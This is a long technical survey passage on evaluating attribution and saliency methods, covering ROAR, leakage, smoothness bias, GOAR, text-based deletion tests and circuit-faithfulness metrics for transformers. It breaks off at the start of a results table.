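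The altered inputs look like ordinary triples of coin flips, but the second value now matches the label 75% of the time. The map kept it in the half of cases where it matched, and the fresh flip matches by chance in half of the rest. A network retrained on these inputs would reach 75% accuracy from a value that originally contained no information about the label. So a fill can hide the outline perfectly and still leak the label, because the map kept values that matched it.

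### Label leakage

A saliency method that explains one class works similarly to the map in the coin example, because it gives high scores to evidence for that class and low scores to evidence against it. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that when that class is the true label, a few top-ranked features can predict the label better than all the features together. They call this label leakage.

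One illustration is a hospital discharge note that contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient's chance of readmission might be 55%. If the saliency map for "readmitted" leaves out "denies", the note seems to report chest pain, and the chance might look like 80%.

Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one removes part of the problem, because the map then depends only on the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that the features such a map selects can't, on average, predict the label better than the full set. The map can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is for some individual patients. Hooker and colleagues explained the predicted class, so label leakage in the strict sense doesn't affect their results. Mask leakage still can, since a tenth of the pixels, plus an outline that hints at the class, may give nearly the accuracy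 of the whole picture without exceeding it.

Jethani and colleagues looked for the effect in ten methods on three medical datasets: heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge notes. Seven of the methods explain a single class. The other three measure how removing features changes the probabilities of all the classes, and rank features higher if they keep those probabilities close to the originals. When the seven explained the true label, many of them scored better with a subset of the features than with the full set, on all three datasets. The improvement was larger than they would expect from errors in the scoring network.

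They then repeated the comparison with the predicted class, and the ranking depended on the dataset. On the heart recordings, REAL-X, one of the three methods that consider all the classes, came first, but its lead over Grad-CAM was small enough that it could be due to chance. On the retina photographs, REAL-X came ninth out of ten and Grad-CAM came last.

### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues scored all the maps with a single network trained on inputs with randomly chosen features missing. Random masks contain no information about the class, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from an outline, and it needs to be trained only once to evaluate every method. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had used this design earlier to detect methods that encode the prediction in their choice of features.

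*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the explained network itself, fine-tuning a copy of it on training pictures with up to 10% of the pixels removed at random. The test then removes a random half of a map's top-ranked pixels and measures how much the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over 50 random draws. It never removes more than 10% of the picture, so the copy sees about as much damage as it saw in training. In a picture of 1,024 pixels, the limit is 102 pixels, which is half of the map's top fifth. When the test covers the map's top half, it removes 102 pixels instead of 256. The paper also runs a matching test on the low-ranked pixels.

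To check whether the test ranks maps correctly, they built a case with a presumed right answer. They took maps from one method and mixed in more and more random noise, assuming that the noisier maps are worse. A good test should put them in order of noise. The table gives the rank correlation with that order when the top-ranked pixels are removed, with the signs arranged so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse:

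| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, unchanged network | 0.68 | −0.81 | −0.77 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

(CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, and LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.)

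F-Fidelity did best or tied for best every time. ROAR put the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order, so adding noise to a map improved its score. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to information leakage and possible trouble with training. Leakage can't be the whole reason, because the deletion test also got the order badly wrong, and it doesn't train a new network that could learn the outlines.

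F-Fidelity's results on the two class-map methods are much weaker, at 0.60 and 0.26. Its perfect scores elsewhere are also less convincing than they seem. Noise makes a map more scattered as well as less accurate, so a test that only measured smoothness would rank the maps in the same order. Each comparison uses noisy versions of one method, so the results don't establish whether the test would rank Grad-CAM correctly against Integrated Gradients. Zheng and colleagues cite ROAD but don't include it in the comparison.

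Fine-tuning makes the copy much more robust to missing pixels. On CIFAR-100, removing 10% of the pixels lowered the original ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, but the copy's only from 73.10% to 72.97%. But the copy is no longer quite the network that the map explains. Zheng and colleagues found that training on heavier masks made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original's predictions, so they chose 10% as a compromise. Fine-tuning a vision transformer lowered its accuracy on intact images from 50.25% to 46.91%.

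Comparing two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. F-Fidelity's fine-tuning takes about as long as one ROAR retraining but happens only once, after which each method needs about 550 seconds. At that rate, ten methods would take roughly 8,400 seconds, compared with nearly 37,000 for ROAR. ROAD would still be far quicker because it requires no training.

### Maps that hide what they depend on

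Training on random masks stops a network from learning the outlines, but a method can still choose features that indicate the predicted class. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested this on film reviews by selecting words according to how strongly they were associated with the predicted label, regardless of which words the model had used. A network trained on random masks reached 83.7% accuracy from ten words per review, and the test didn't flag the selections as suspicious.

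*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this problem in general terms. An explanation is "encoding" if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even when the values of those features are already known. The paper cites a case from *Have We Learned to Explain?* in which methods trained to explain handwritten digits selected a black background pixel whose position alone predicted the digit more than 90% of the time.

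They tested three ways of scoring on pictures made of four patches. The right-hand patches each show a cat or a dog, and the colour at the top left determines which of the two animals sets the label. A map that shows only the relevant animal hides the colour, although the colour decided which animal to show. Higher scores are better:

| What the map shows | ROAR | Network trained on random masks | STRIPE-X |
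|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Only the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the bottom-right animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position gives away the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives the first two maps the same score. After either map's features are removed, the remaining patches predict the label no better than a coin flip, which is what a score of 0.69 means here. So ROAR can penalise a good map for a visible outline, and it can also give the best possible score to a map that conceals an important feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the second failure is possible in general.

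The network trained on random masks gives the complete map the highest score, and the paper that introduces STRIPE-X proves that the network's best possible score always goes to a map that isn't encoding. But the network scores the map that hides the colour above the one that always shows the same patch. STRIPE-X reverses that order by subtracting a penalty for how much the choice of features reveals about the label.

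Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on what the reader wants from a map. The map that always shows the bottom-right animal hides nothing, but when the colour selects the top-right animal, the map shows a patch that had no effect on the label. The other map always shows the animal that determined the label but hides the colour that selected it. STRIPE-X ranks the first map higher by design, since Puli and colleagues require a good score to place every non-encoding map above every encoding one.

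## Can a map score better while saying less about the model?

Blurring an attribution map doesn't require access to the network it explains, so the blurred map can't contain any information about the network that the original lacked. Yet the blurred map usually scores better on ROAR. Junhwa Song, Keumgang Cha and Junghoon Seo reported this in 2023 in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They trace the effect to a bias towards blurry masks.

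### What processing can't add

The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. A quantity computed from data alone can't contain more information about any third thing than the data does.

Let A be an attribution map and Ã the same map after processing. Let Z stand for the explained network together with the choice of saliency method. Then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

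Conditioning on X fixes the image, so both sides measure only what the map reveals about Z. The processing step may use the map's scores and fresh random numbers, but not the image, the label or the network.

ROAR instead measures how well a new network can predict the class from the altered images. The inequality doesn't limit that, because ROAR removes different pixels for the original and processed maps. If the pixels removed for the processed map happen to contain more of the class information, that map gets the better score.

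Song and colleagues use an image of two pixels to prove that a map can score better while carrying less information about the model. Both pixels are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the label equals x₁. Z is a third coin flip, 1 or 2, and the explained model relies on pixel Z. The map is (2, 1) when Z is 1 and (1, 2) when Z is 2, so anyone who sees the map knows Z. ROAR at 50% overwrites the higher-scoring pixel with 0.

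The retrained network is not given Z. A quarter of the time its input is (1, 0), and the label is always 1. Another quarter of the time the input is (0, 1), and the two labels are equally likely. In the remaining half the input is (0, 0), and the label is 0 three times out of four. The network's best possible accuracy is therefore 75%.

If we replace the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with that sum minus 0.5, the new map is always (3, 2.5), because the sum is always 3. ROAR then always deletes x₁, and the remaining pixel is unrelated to the label.

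| | Original map | Processed map |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Z | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the label left in the image | 0.34 bits | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy after retraining | 75% | 50% |

The processed map gets the best possible ROAR score and contains no information about the model.

The example is valid, but information about Z is an odd measure of an explanation's quality. The processed map always ranks x₁ first, which is correct for any model that predicts the label well. A model that relies on x₂ predicts no better than chance, but after processing, the map can no longer be used to distinguish it from an accurate model. Z also includes the choice of saliency method, so a quirk that shows Integrated Gradients produced a map counts as information even if it reveals nothing about the network.

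The theorem also proves only that processing adds no information, not that it removes any. A Gaussian blur can be reversed in exact arithmetic, so it may lose nothing. The introduction to the 2026 revision describes processed maps as "carrying less information", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* concludes more carefully in its abstract that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map carries more information about the model. The theorem does support that weaker claim, which is enough for the criticism.

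### One block against scattered pixels

The simplest experiment uses no saliency method. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs covering 200 species, Song and colleagues compared two ways of deleting pixels at random. One scatters the deleted pixels over the image, as the usual random ranking does, and the other deletes a single random rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent:

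| Pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither pattern depends on the network or the class, so faithfulness and mask leakage can't explain the difference. The likely cause is again that neighbouring pixels repeat each other. When a random 90% of the pixels disappear, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels keeps ten on average, and the chance that it loses all of them is about 1 in 38,000, so every part of the bird survives at low resolution. A rectangle with 90% of the area and the same proportions as the image covers about 95% of its width and height, leaving only a thin frame.

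This makes the random ranking a weak control for any map that marks whole regions. In Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap results, the lowest accuracy with 90% of the pixels deleted was 5.20%, for VarGrad on Guided Backprop. A random rectangle reached 5.3% on the other bird dataset. The datasets and training differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a map could evidently beat scattered random pixels by a wide margin just by clustering its top-ranked pixels.

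### Blurring real maps

Song and colleagues tested this on real maps for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, with nine maps per dataset. These included squared versions of the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, as well as VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. The researchers processed each map in two ways. A Gaussian blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. Both turn isolated high scores into patches.

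They deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged five runs, which gives 81 comparisons between a processed map and its original. The table counts how often processing lowered accuracy, which is an improvement for the map:

| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If processing made no difference, it would lower accuracy by chance in about 40 of the 81 comparisons. But the counts record only the direction of each change, and Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200, which has the largest images of the three datasets. The comparisons also share datasets and base maps, so they amount to fewer than 81 independent results.

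The ROAD variant fills deleted pixels from their neighbours to hide the mask's outline, but this doesn't remove the advantage of maps that mark large connected regions, and may even add to it. The fill restores a scattered pixel almost exactly, while it can only fill the middle of a large hole with a blur.

Song and colleagues also measured how blurry the masks were, using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a yes-or-no mask, this is the number of borders between deleted and kept pixels. A hundred deleted pixels in a 10 by 10 square have 40 such borders, while a hundred scattered so that none touch have 400. Maps with lower total variation gave lower accuracy after retraining. For the unprocessed maps, a straight-line fit explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy across all nine combinations of dataset and deletion fraction.

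That correlation alone would be weak evidence, because each line is based on only about ten maps and the better methods might also produce smoother maps. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence because it changes a map's smoothness while keeping the method and network the same.

The exception was Grad-CAM, for which blurring and max-pooling gave inconclusive results on every dataset. Its maps start as a small grid that is enlarged to the size of the image, so they are already smooth and further blurring changes little. This is what one would expect if smoothness is the cause.

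### Earlier signs

The most critical 2019 reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues suspected that the style of a map might matter, and so did a more favourable reviewer. The latter expected a coarse Grad-CAM heatmap, of perhaps 14 by 14 cells, to do well because it avoids pixel-level noise. That reviewer also thought a smooth map might remove whole objects, as SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did. Hooker and colleagues stressed that neither method has to do this.

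Later studies that added Grad-CAM supported the prediction. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop by a wide margin under ROAR, on both CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap. The paper's own method, PruneGrad, removes the neurons that contribute least to one prediction and then takes the gradient of the remaining network. The detailed version of PruneGrad did not beat Grad-CAM, but a version that computes the map at a middle layer and enlarges it did. The paper suggests that grainy maps leave parts of each feature uncovered, and the retrained network can still use those parts, while enlarged maps cover features completely.

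The same enlargement hurt both methods on another test in that paper, in which the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. A map that explains the network should then change a great deal, but the coarse maps changed less than PruneGrad's detailed maps.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* smoothed its InputIBA maps to test the suspicion that Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations scored better because smooth maps cover more area. Song and colleagues later ran a larger version of this experiment.

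An even earlier admission is in Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, which introduced FullGrad. This method combines the gradient at the input with gradients from every layer of the network, then takes absolute values, rescales them and enlarges the smaller maps. On CIFAR-100, FullGrad lowered accuracy under ROAR more than Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-Squared did. But Srinivas and Fleuret say that this processing is suited to ROAR and to pixel deletion. It did badly when the task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by removing strokes. Enlarging the maps without the other steps worked much better on that task but did worse under ROAR. They advise practitioners to choose the processing according to the metric that matters for their application, which is hard to reconcile with using the same metric to decide which map is faithful.

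Smoothness may also explain most of the 50-point gain that remained for SmoothGrad-Squared after accounting for signs. Suppose the gradient at each pixel varies randomly around zero across noisy copies of the image, by an amount that changes slowly from one part of the image to another. The square of a single gradient then fluctuates from pixel to pixel by about 140% of its average size, and so does the square of an average of 15 gradients. Averaging 15 squared gradients cuts the fluctuation to about 37%, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores and the deleted pixels form patches. This model is simplified, but it fits the observation by Hooker and colleagues that the mean gradient is often much smaller than the mean squared gradient. It would also explain why squaring has to come before averaging.

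Adding noise makes masks less smooth, yet Zheng and colleagues found that it improved the ROAR scores of Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100. Mask leakage could be responsible, since a network can recognise the outline of a compact region, and noise breaks that outline up. If so, smoothness can raise or lower a map's score, depending on how much the mask's outline reveals about the class.

### Is the smoother map the better one?

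Song and colleagues treat the gain from blurring as a flaw in the test. But blurred maps may be better explanations, in which case their higher ROAR scores are correct.

The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text in the classical sense, though only the plain text is useful to an ordinary reader. They define information by how much the best predictor in a permitted set improves when given the data. Under this definition, processing can increase information, and the classical measure is the special case where every predictor is allowed. They don't discuss saliency maps, but a person looking at a heatmap is also a limited reader, and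 may find it hard to average thousands of speckles by eye.

Evidence also suggests that much of the speckle has little to do with what a network has learned. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced it through the layers of a ResNet-50 and found that it increased sharply at each max-pooling step. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so only that position receives a gradient during backpropagation, which produces a checkerboard pattern. The pattern was similar in an untrained network, and weaker when they replaced max-pooling with averaging.

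They then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and checked how well the filtered gradient predicted the network's response to small changes in the image. It did almost as well as the full gradient, and much better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. This is the most useful part of their evidence because it doesn't involve deleting pixels.

Their main result is less convincing. Filtering raised every gradient-based method's score on a measure that combines the insertion and deletion tests, but they had chosen the amount of filtering for each network and method to maximise that same measure on training images. This choice also depends on the network, so the data processing inequality does not strictly apply.

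Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested the effect of smoothing attribution maps, using images made of four photographs in a grid. They scored each map by the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class under study. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on images 448 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients on the input pixels beat Grad-CAM on a VGG19 network. But in an ordinary network the other photographs can influence the class score, so attribution on them isn't necessarily a mistake.

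A second version of the grid test connects each class score to only one of the photographs, so the others can't affect it. In this version, smoothing lowered the maps' scores slightly because it spread attribution across the borders between photographs. Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grid. When two photographs showed the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could influence the class score. A smooth map can therefore mark a region that the network couldn't have used.

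Rao and colleagues also explain why adding up scores over a region makes sense. In networks built from piecewise linear parts, the products of gradient and input add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. If four neighbouring pixels have scores of 6, −5, 4 and −4, the values mostly cancel and the region contributes 1 in total. Blurring the map approximates this sum, but smoothing gradient times input did not help on networks with batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the values between layers.

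Smoothing probably makes some gradient maps a better guide to the regions a network uses, but less precise about the borders of those regions. ROAR can't provide evidence for this, because a random rectangle gets the same kind of boost in its score. Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR but reporting the total variation of the masks alongside the scores. A stricter control would be to blur a random ranking until it is as smooth as the map under test, and to credit the map only for the accuracy lost beyond what the blurred ranking causes.

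### Subtracting the map instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) change how the test removes information in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. (Seo also co-authored the paper on ROAR's pitfalls.) They object that ROAR either keeps a pixel or removes it completely. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. A map of (1, 2, 0) matches these differences, while a map of (2, 1, 0) swaps the first two. With either map, the images can still be told apart after one pixel is deleted and are almost identical after two, so ROAR gives both maps the same score.

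GOAR works as follows.

1. Compute the attribution map of each image and subtract a multiple of it from the image.
2. Add a little random noise, then use a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) to turn the result back into a natural-looking image.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Repeat with larger multiples, and count every image that a network has misclassified at any strength so far.

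The running count is necessary because subtracting too much can make the classes distinguishable again. If one class has the value +1 and the other −1, subtracting the right amount moves both to 0. Subtracting twice as much swaps them, and a retrained network learns to tell them apart from the swapped values.

The diffusion step deals with a form of leakage. Without it, the new networks learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps, and every saliency method did worse than a random map.

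Park and colleagues first tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, all of which differ between the two classes. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct map. GOAR gave better scores to the less noisy maps, but ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level, because a few remaining features are enough to tell the classes apart. They also used three tabular datasets with a simple model whose important features are known, and compared each test's scores with six measures of how well a map matches those features. Across all 18 combinations of dataset and measure, GOAR correlated positively with the measures and ROAR correlated negatively.

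These results are weaker evidence for GOAR than they appear. When the simple model is a logistic regression, its coefficients are the natural choice for the known answer, and the plain gradient of its raw score equals them exactly. Moving an input along the coefficients is also the most efficient way to change a linear model's output, so GOAR is inherently biased toward the gradient. On the real image and tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored best under GOAR, nearly the reverse of the 2019 ROAR results, in which SmoothGrad on gradients was among the worst. The way a test removes information partly determines which method scores best, as with replacement values in the deletion test.

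GOAR also doesn't settle the question of smooth maps, because Park and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad-Squared. Both methods produce scores that are never negative, so subtracting them can only darken an image, even where brightening it would remove the evidence for the class. Park and colleagues also warn that the diffusion model may fail to clean up smooth, large-scale traces. A retrained network could then use those traces to stay accurate, which would count against smooth maps, the opposite of the bias in ROAR.

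## Do the problems carry over from images to language models?

Most of them do. A deletion test on text still needs a replacement value, a sentence with half its words missing can still be unlike anything the model saw in training, and redundant words can still hide the merits of a good attribution map. The bias towards smooth masks belongs mainly to images. It depends on neighbouring pixels repeating each other, which neighbouring words rarely do. (Deleting a whole clause may still do more damage than deleting the same number of scattered words, so a weaker version of the bias is possible in text.)

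Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a saliency method for text scores each token. Deleting a token would shorten the text, and the text's length can be a clue to the answer. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Andreas Madsen and three colleagues therefore replaced each token they wanted to remove with a special symbol that stands for a hidden word.

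### Recomputing the scores after each retraining

Suppose a model classifies the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." based on the word "great". A faithful map ranks "great" first, but the map scores poorly under ROAR because the model retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead. The Mila group's version, Recursive ROAR, is meant to address this problem.

1. Train a model and compute a score for every token in every text.
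2. Hide the top-ranked 10% of the tokens.
3. Train a new model on the altered texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute new scores from the new model and hide another 10%, keeping the earlier tokens hidden.
5. Repeat until every token is hidden, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

Once "great" is removed, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" highly and the next round removes it.

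The group tested Recursive ROAR on the 16-feature problem from the original ROAR study, in which the four informative features all carry the same signal. When the weights of a linear model served as the saliency map, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On real hospital records, the plain gradient beat the random ranking only when the group recomputed the scores.

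Hiding 10% at a time can still miss redundant words, because several copies of the same clue may survive a round. The group therefore also hid one token per round for ten rounds. In a question-answering task, hiding ten tokens this way with the plain gradient cut accuracy to 30%, while hiding about 30 tokens in a single round left it at 65%. So the usual version understates how good some maps are.

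### Does one method win on text?

To compare methods across datasets, the Mila group reduced each set of results to one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let bᵢ be the performance after hiding a fraction xᵢ of the tokens at random, pᵢ the performance when the saliency method chooses them, and b_end the performance with every token hidden. Then

RACU = (area between bᵢ and pᵢ) / (area between bᵢ and b_end)

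Suppose a model's performance is 90%, 80% and 50% when none, half and all of the tokens are hidden at random, and 90%, 60% and 50% when they are hidden in the order a saliency method ranks them. The area between the two curves is 10 and the largest possible area is 25, so the method scores 40%. A random ranking scores zero, and a method that does worse than random scores below zero.

The group tested eight datasets: two of film reviews, two of hospital records that average over 2,200 tokens, one of sentence pairs (SNLI) in which the model has to say whether one sentence follows from the other, and three of artificial questions (bAbI) that require one, two or three sentences from a passage. They used a small recurrent network (an LSTM) and RoBERTa, a transformer with 125 million parameters. The LSTM has an attention layer, which weights the tokens before the network answers, and those weights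 served as a fourth map alongside the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. These are some of the RACU scores, in percent:

| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, plain gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, plain gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
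| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Three-sentence questions | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every dataset and model. On the sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients was the worst method for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. For the LSTM, attention scored highest on five of the eight datasets and the plain gradient on none. For RoBERTa, the plain gradient scored highest on five and Integrated Gradients on three, though some of the gaps are within the noise. The group concluded that nobody can recommend a method in general and that practitioners have to test the methods on each combination of task and model. Integrated Gradients also took about two thirds of the total computing time, because it needs 50 gradients per text.

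The standard methods did far better here than on images. Of the 56 scores, 53 are above zero, whereas the base methods in the 2019 study did worse than the random ranking almost everywhere. Recomputing the scores and the treatment of signs probably both helped. The plain gradient has one number per vocabulary entry for each token, and the group took the norm of those numbers, which can't be negative.

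The group says Recursive ROAR evaluates the faithfulness of a model architecture, so it still doesn't test a particular model. It is also open to label leakage, because the maps explained the true label instead of the predicted one. On the three-sentence questions, RoBERTa's performance rose as Integrated Gradients removed more tokens, so the method's score of −27.9 may partly reflect this leak. The group argues the leak can only make a method look worse than it is. But it need not affect every method equally, so it can still change the ranking.

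### Training a model to expect missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) later found a way to avoid retraining, described in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. RoBERTa learns language by guessing hidden words, so it has already been trained on the symbol that marks them. But models of this kind usually train with only 12% or 15% of the words hidden, and they may lose the ability to handle the symbol when someone fine-tunes them for a task. With every word hidden, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

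To fix this, they changed the fine-tuning. For half of the texts in each training batch, they picked a random share between 0% and 100% and hid that share of the tokens, chosen at random. They left the other texts intact. Zheng and colleagues did something similar for images with F-Fidelity, but they fine-tuned a copy of the network. Here, the model under test is the one people would use.

On 16 datasets, this training didn't reduce performance on intact texts, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Some runs of the larger RoBERTa did not converge on two of the artificial tasks.

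Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the altered texts still resembled the model's training data, which Hooker and colleagues had assumed but not tested. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked texts, then used a statistical test to see whether texts masked according to a saliency map produced unusual activations. Masked texts passed consistently only with the new training, except on a few datasets when every token was hidden. A pass doesn't prove that the texts resemble the training data, because the test may fail to detect a difference.

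They then repeated the procedure of Recursive ROAR without training any new models. After hiding a tenth of the tokens, they recomputed the scores on what was left of the text and hid the next tenth. These are RACU scores, in percent, for a film-review dataset (SST2) and the two-sentence questions, with the Recursive ROAR scores in the last column for each:

| Method | Film reviews | Film reviews, Recursive ROAR | Two-sentence questions | Two-sentence questions, Recursive ROAR |
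|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient times input, sign ignored | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, sign ignored | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

On the film reviews, the two tests rank the three methods they share in the same order. On the questions, Integrated Gradients moved from last to first, although the three new scores are too close to rank reliably. Scores can exceed 100% because a signed method can hide only the evidence for the right answer and leave the evidence for the wrong one, so the model does worse than it would with no words at all.

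The top two methods, leave-one-out and beam search, have an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness. Leave-one-out hides one token at a time and records the change in output, which is nearly what the test does. Beam search looks for the order of deletions that hurts the model most, so it optimises the test score directly. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods of this kind become more faithful once the model can handle hidden words. That is plausible, but they couldn't compare the same methods on an ordinary model, because the test isn't valid for ordinary models.

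The approach tests the model in use, works on a single text and takes little compute. Like other tests that train on random masks, it also avoids mask leakage. But developers have to train the model this way from the start, so an auditor can't apply the test to an existing model. The experiments also cover only classification with models that learn by filling in hidden words, whereas the generative models behind chatbots learn by predicting the next word. Madsen and colleagues suggest telling a generative model in its prompt that some words are missing, but they leave this for future work.

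### Switching off parts inside the model

Some explanations of language models concern their internal parts instead of their input words. Researchers describe a circuit, a small set of components and connections thought to produce a behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. To test a circuit, researchers leave it running and ablate everything else, meaning they overwrite the other components' outputs (activations), then check whether the model still behaves as before.

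Ablation also needs a replacement value. Researchers can use zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on a different prompt, which they call resampling.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter. Their main example was a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name to the wrong one:

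score = (circuit's preference for the right name) / (full model's preference) × 100%

The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87% when they replaced whole components with average activations at chosen token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Overwriting individual connections instead of whole components gave a median well over 100%. Scores were lower with resampled activations than with averages, and lower when every token position was overwritten than when only chosen ones were. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

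Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The second calculation also gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

In another task, a model names the sport that a famous athlete plays. With resampling, the circuit was right 0% of the time, while guessing among the three sports would be right 33% of the time. The replacement activations came from prompts about athletes in other sports, so they added evidence for a wrong answer. Hooker and colleagues worried that deleting pixels from images could likewise introduce new evidence.

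Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling the connection's value preserves that information, so a correct circuit can omit the connection, but replacing the value with zeros destroys the information, so a correct circuit must then include it. Three automatic circuit-finding algorithms looked flawed when judged against the circuit that is correct under zeroing, but perfect when judged against the one that is correct under resampling.

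They conclude that the right circuit depends on the values used to replace the removed components' activations, as well as on the prompts. For the names task, replacing activations with zeros suits someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, while replacing them with their averages suits someone who takes that decision as given and wants to know how the model picks the name. The baseline in Integrated Gradients plays much the same role.

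### A shared benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes these choices so that people can compare methods under the same conditions. For circuits, it covers the names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. It always overwrites activations with those from a matched prompt that has a different answer, called a counterfactual. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

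f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the preference for the right answer, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything overwritten. MIB calculates f at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under it, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

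Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on this benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Their results include edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. The method needs its own replacement activation, and they list versions that use counterfactual activations, averages, or the constant that harms the model's performance least ("optimal"). The last row scores how well each version recovers circuits planted in networks, so higher is better there.

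| Test | Counterfactual | Average | Optimal | Random circuit |
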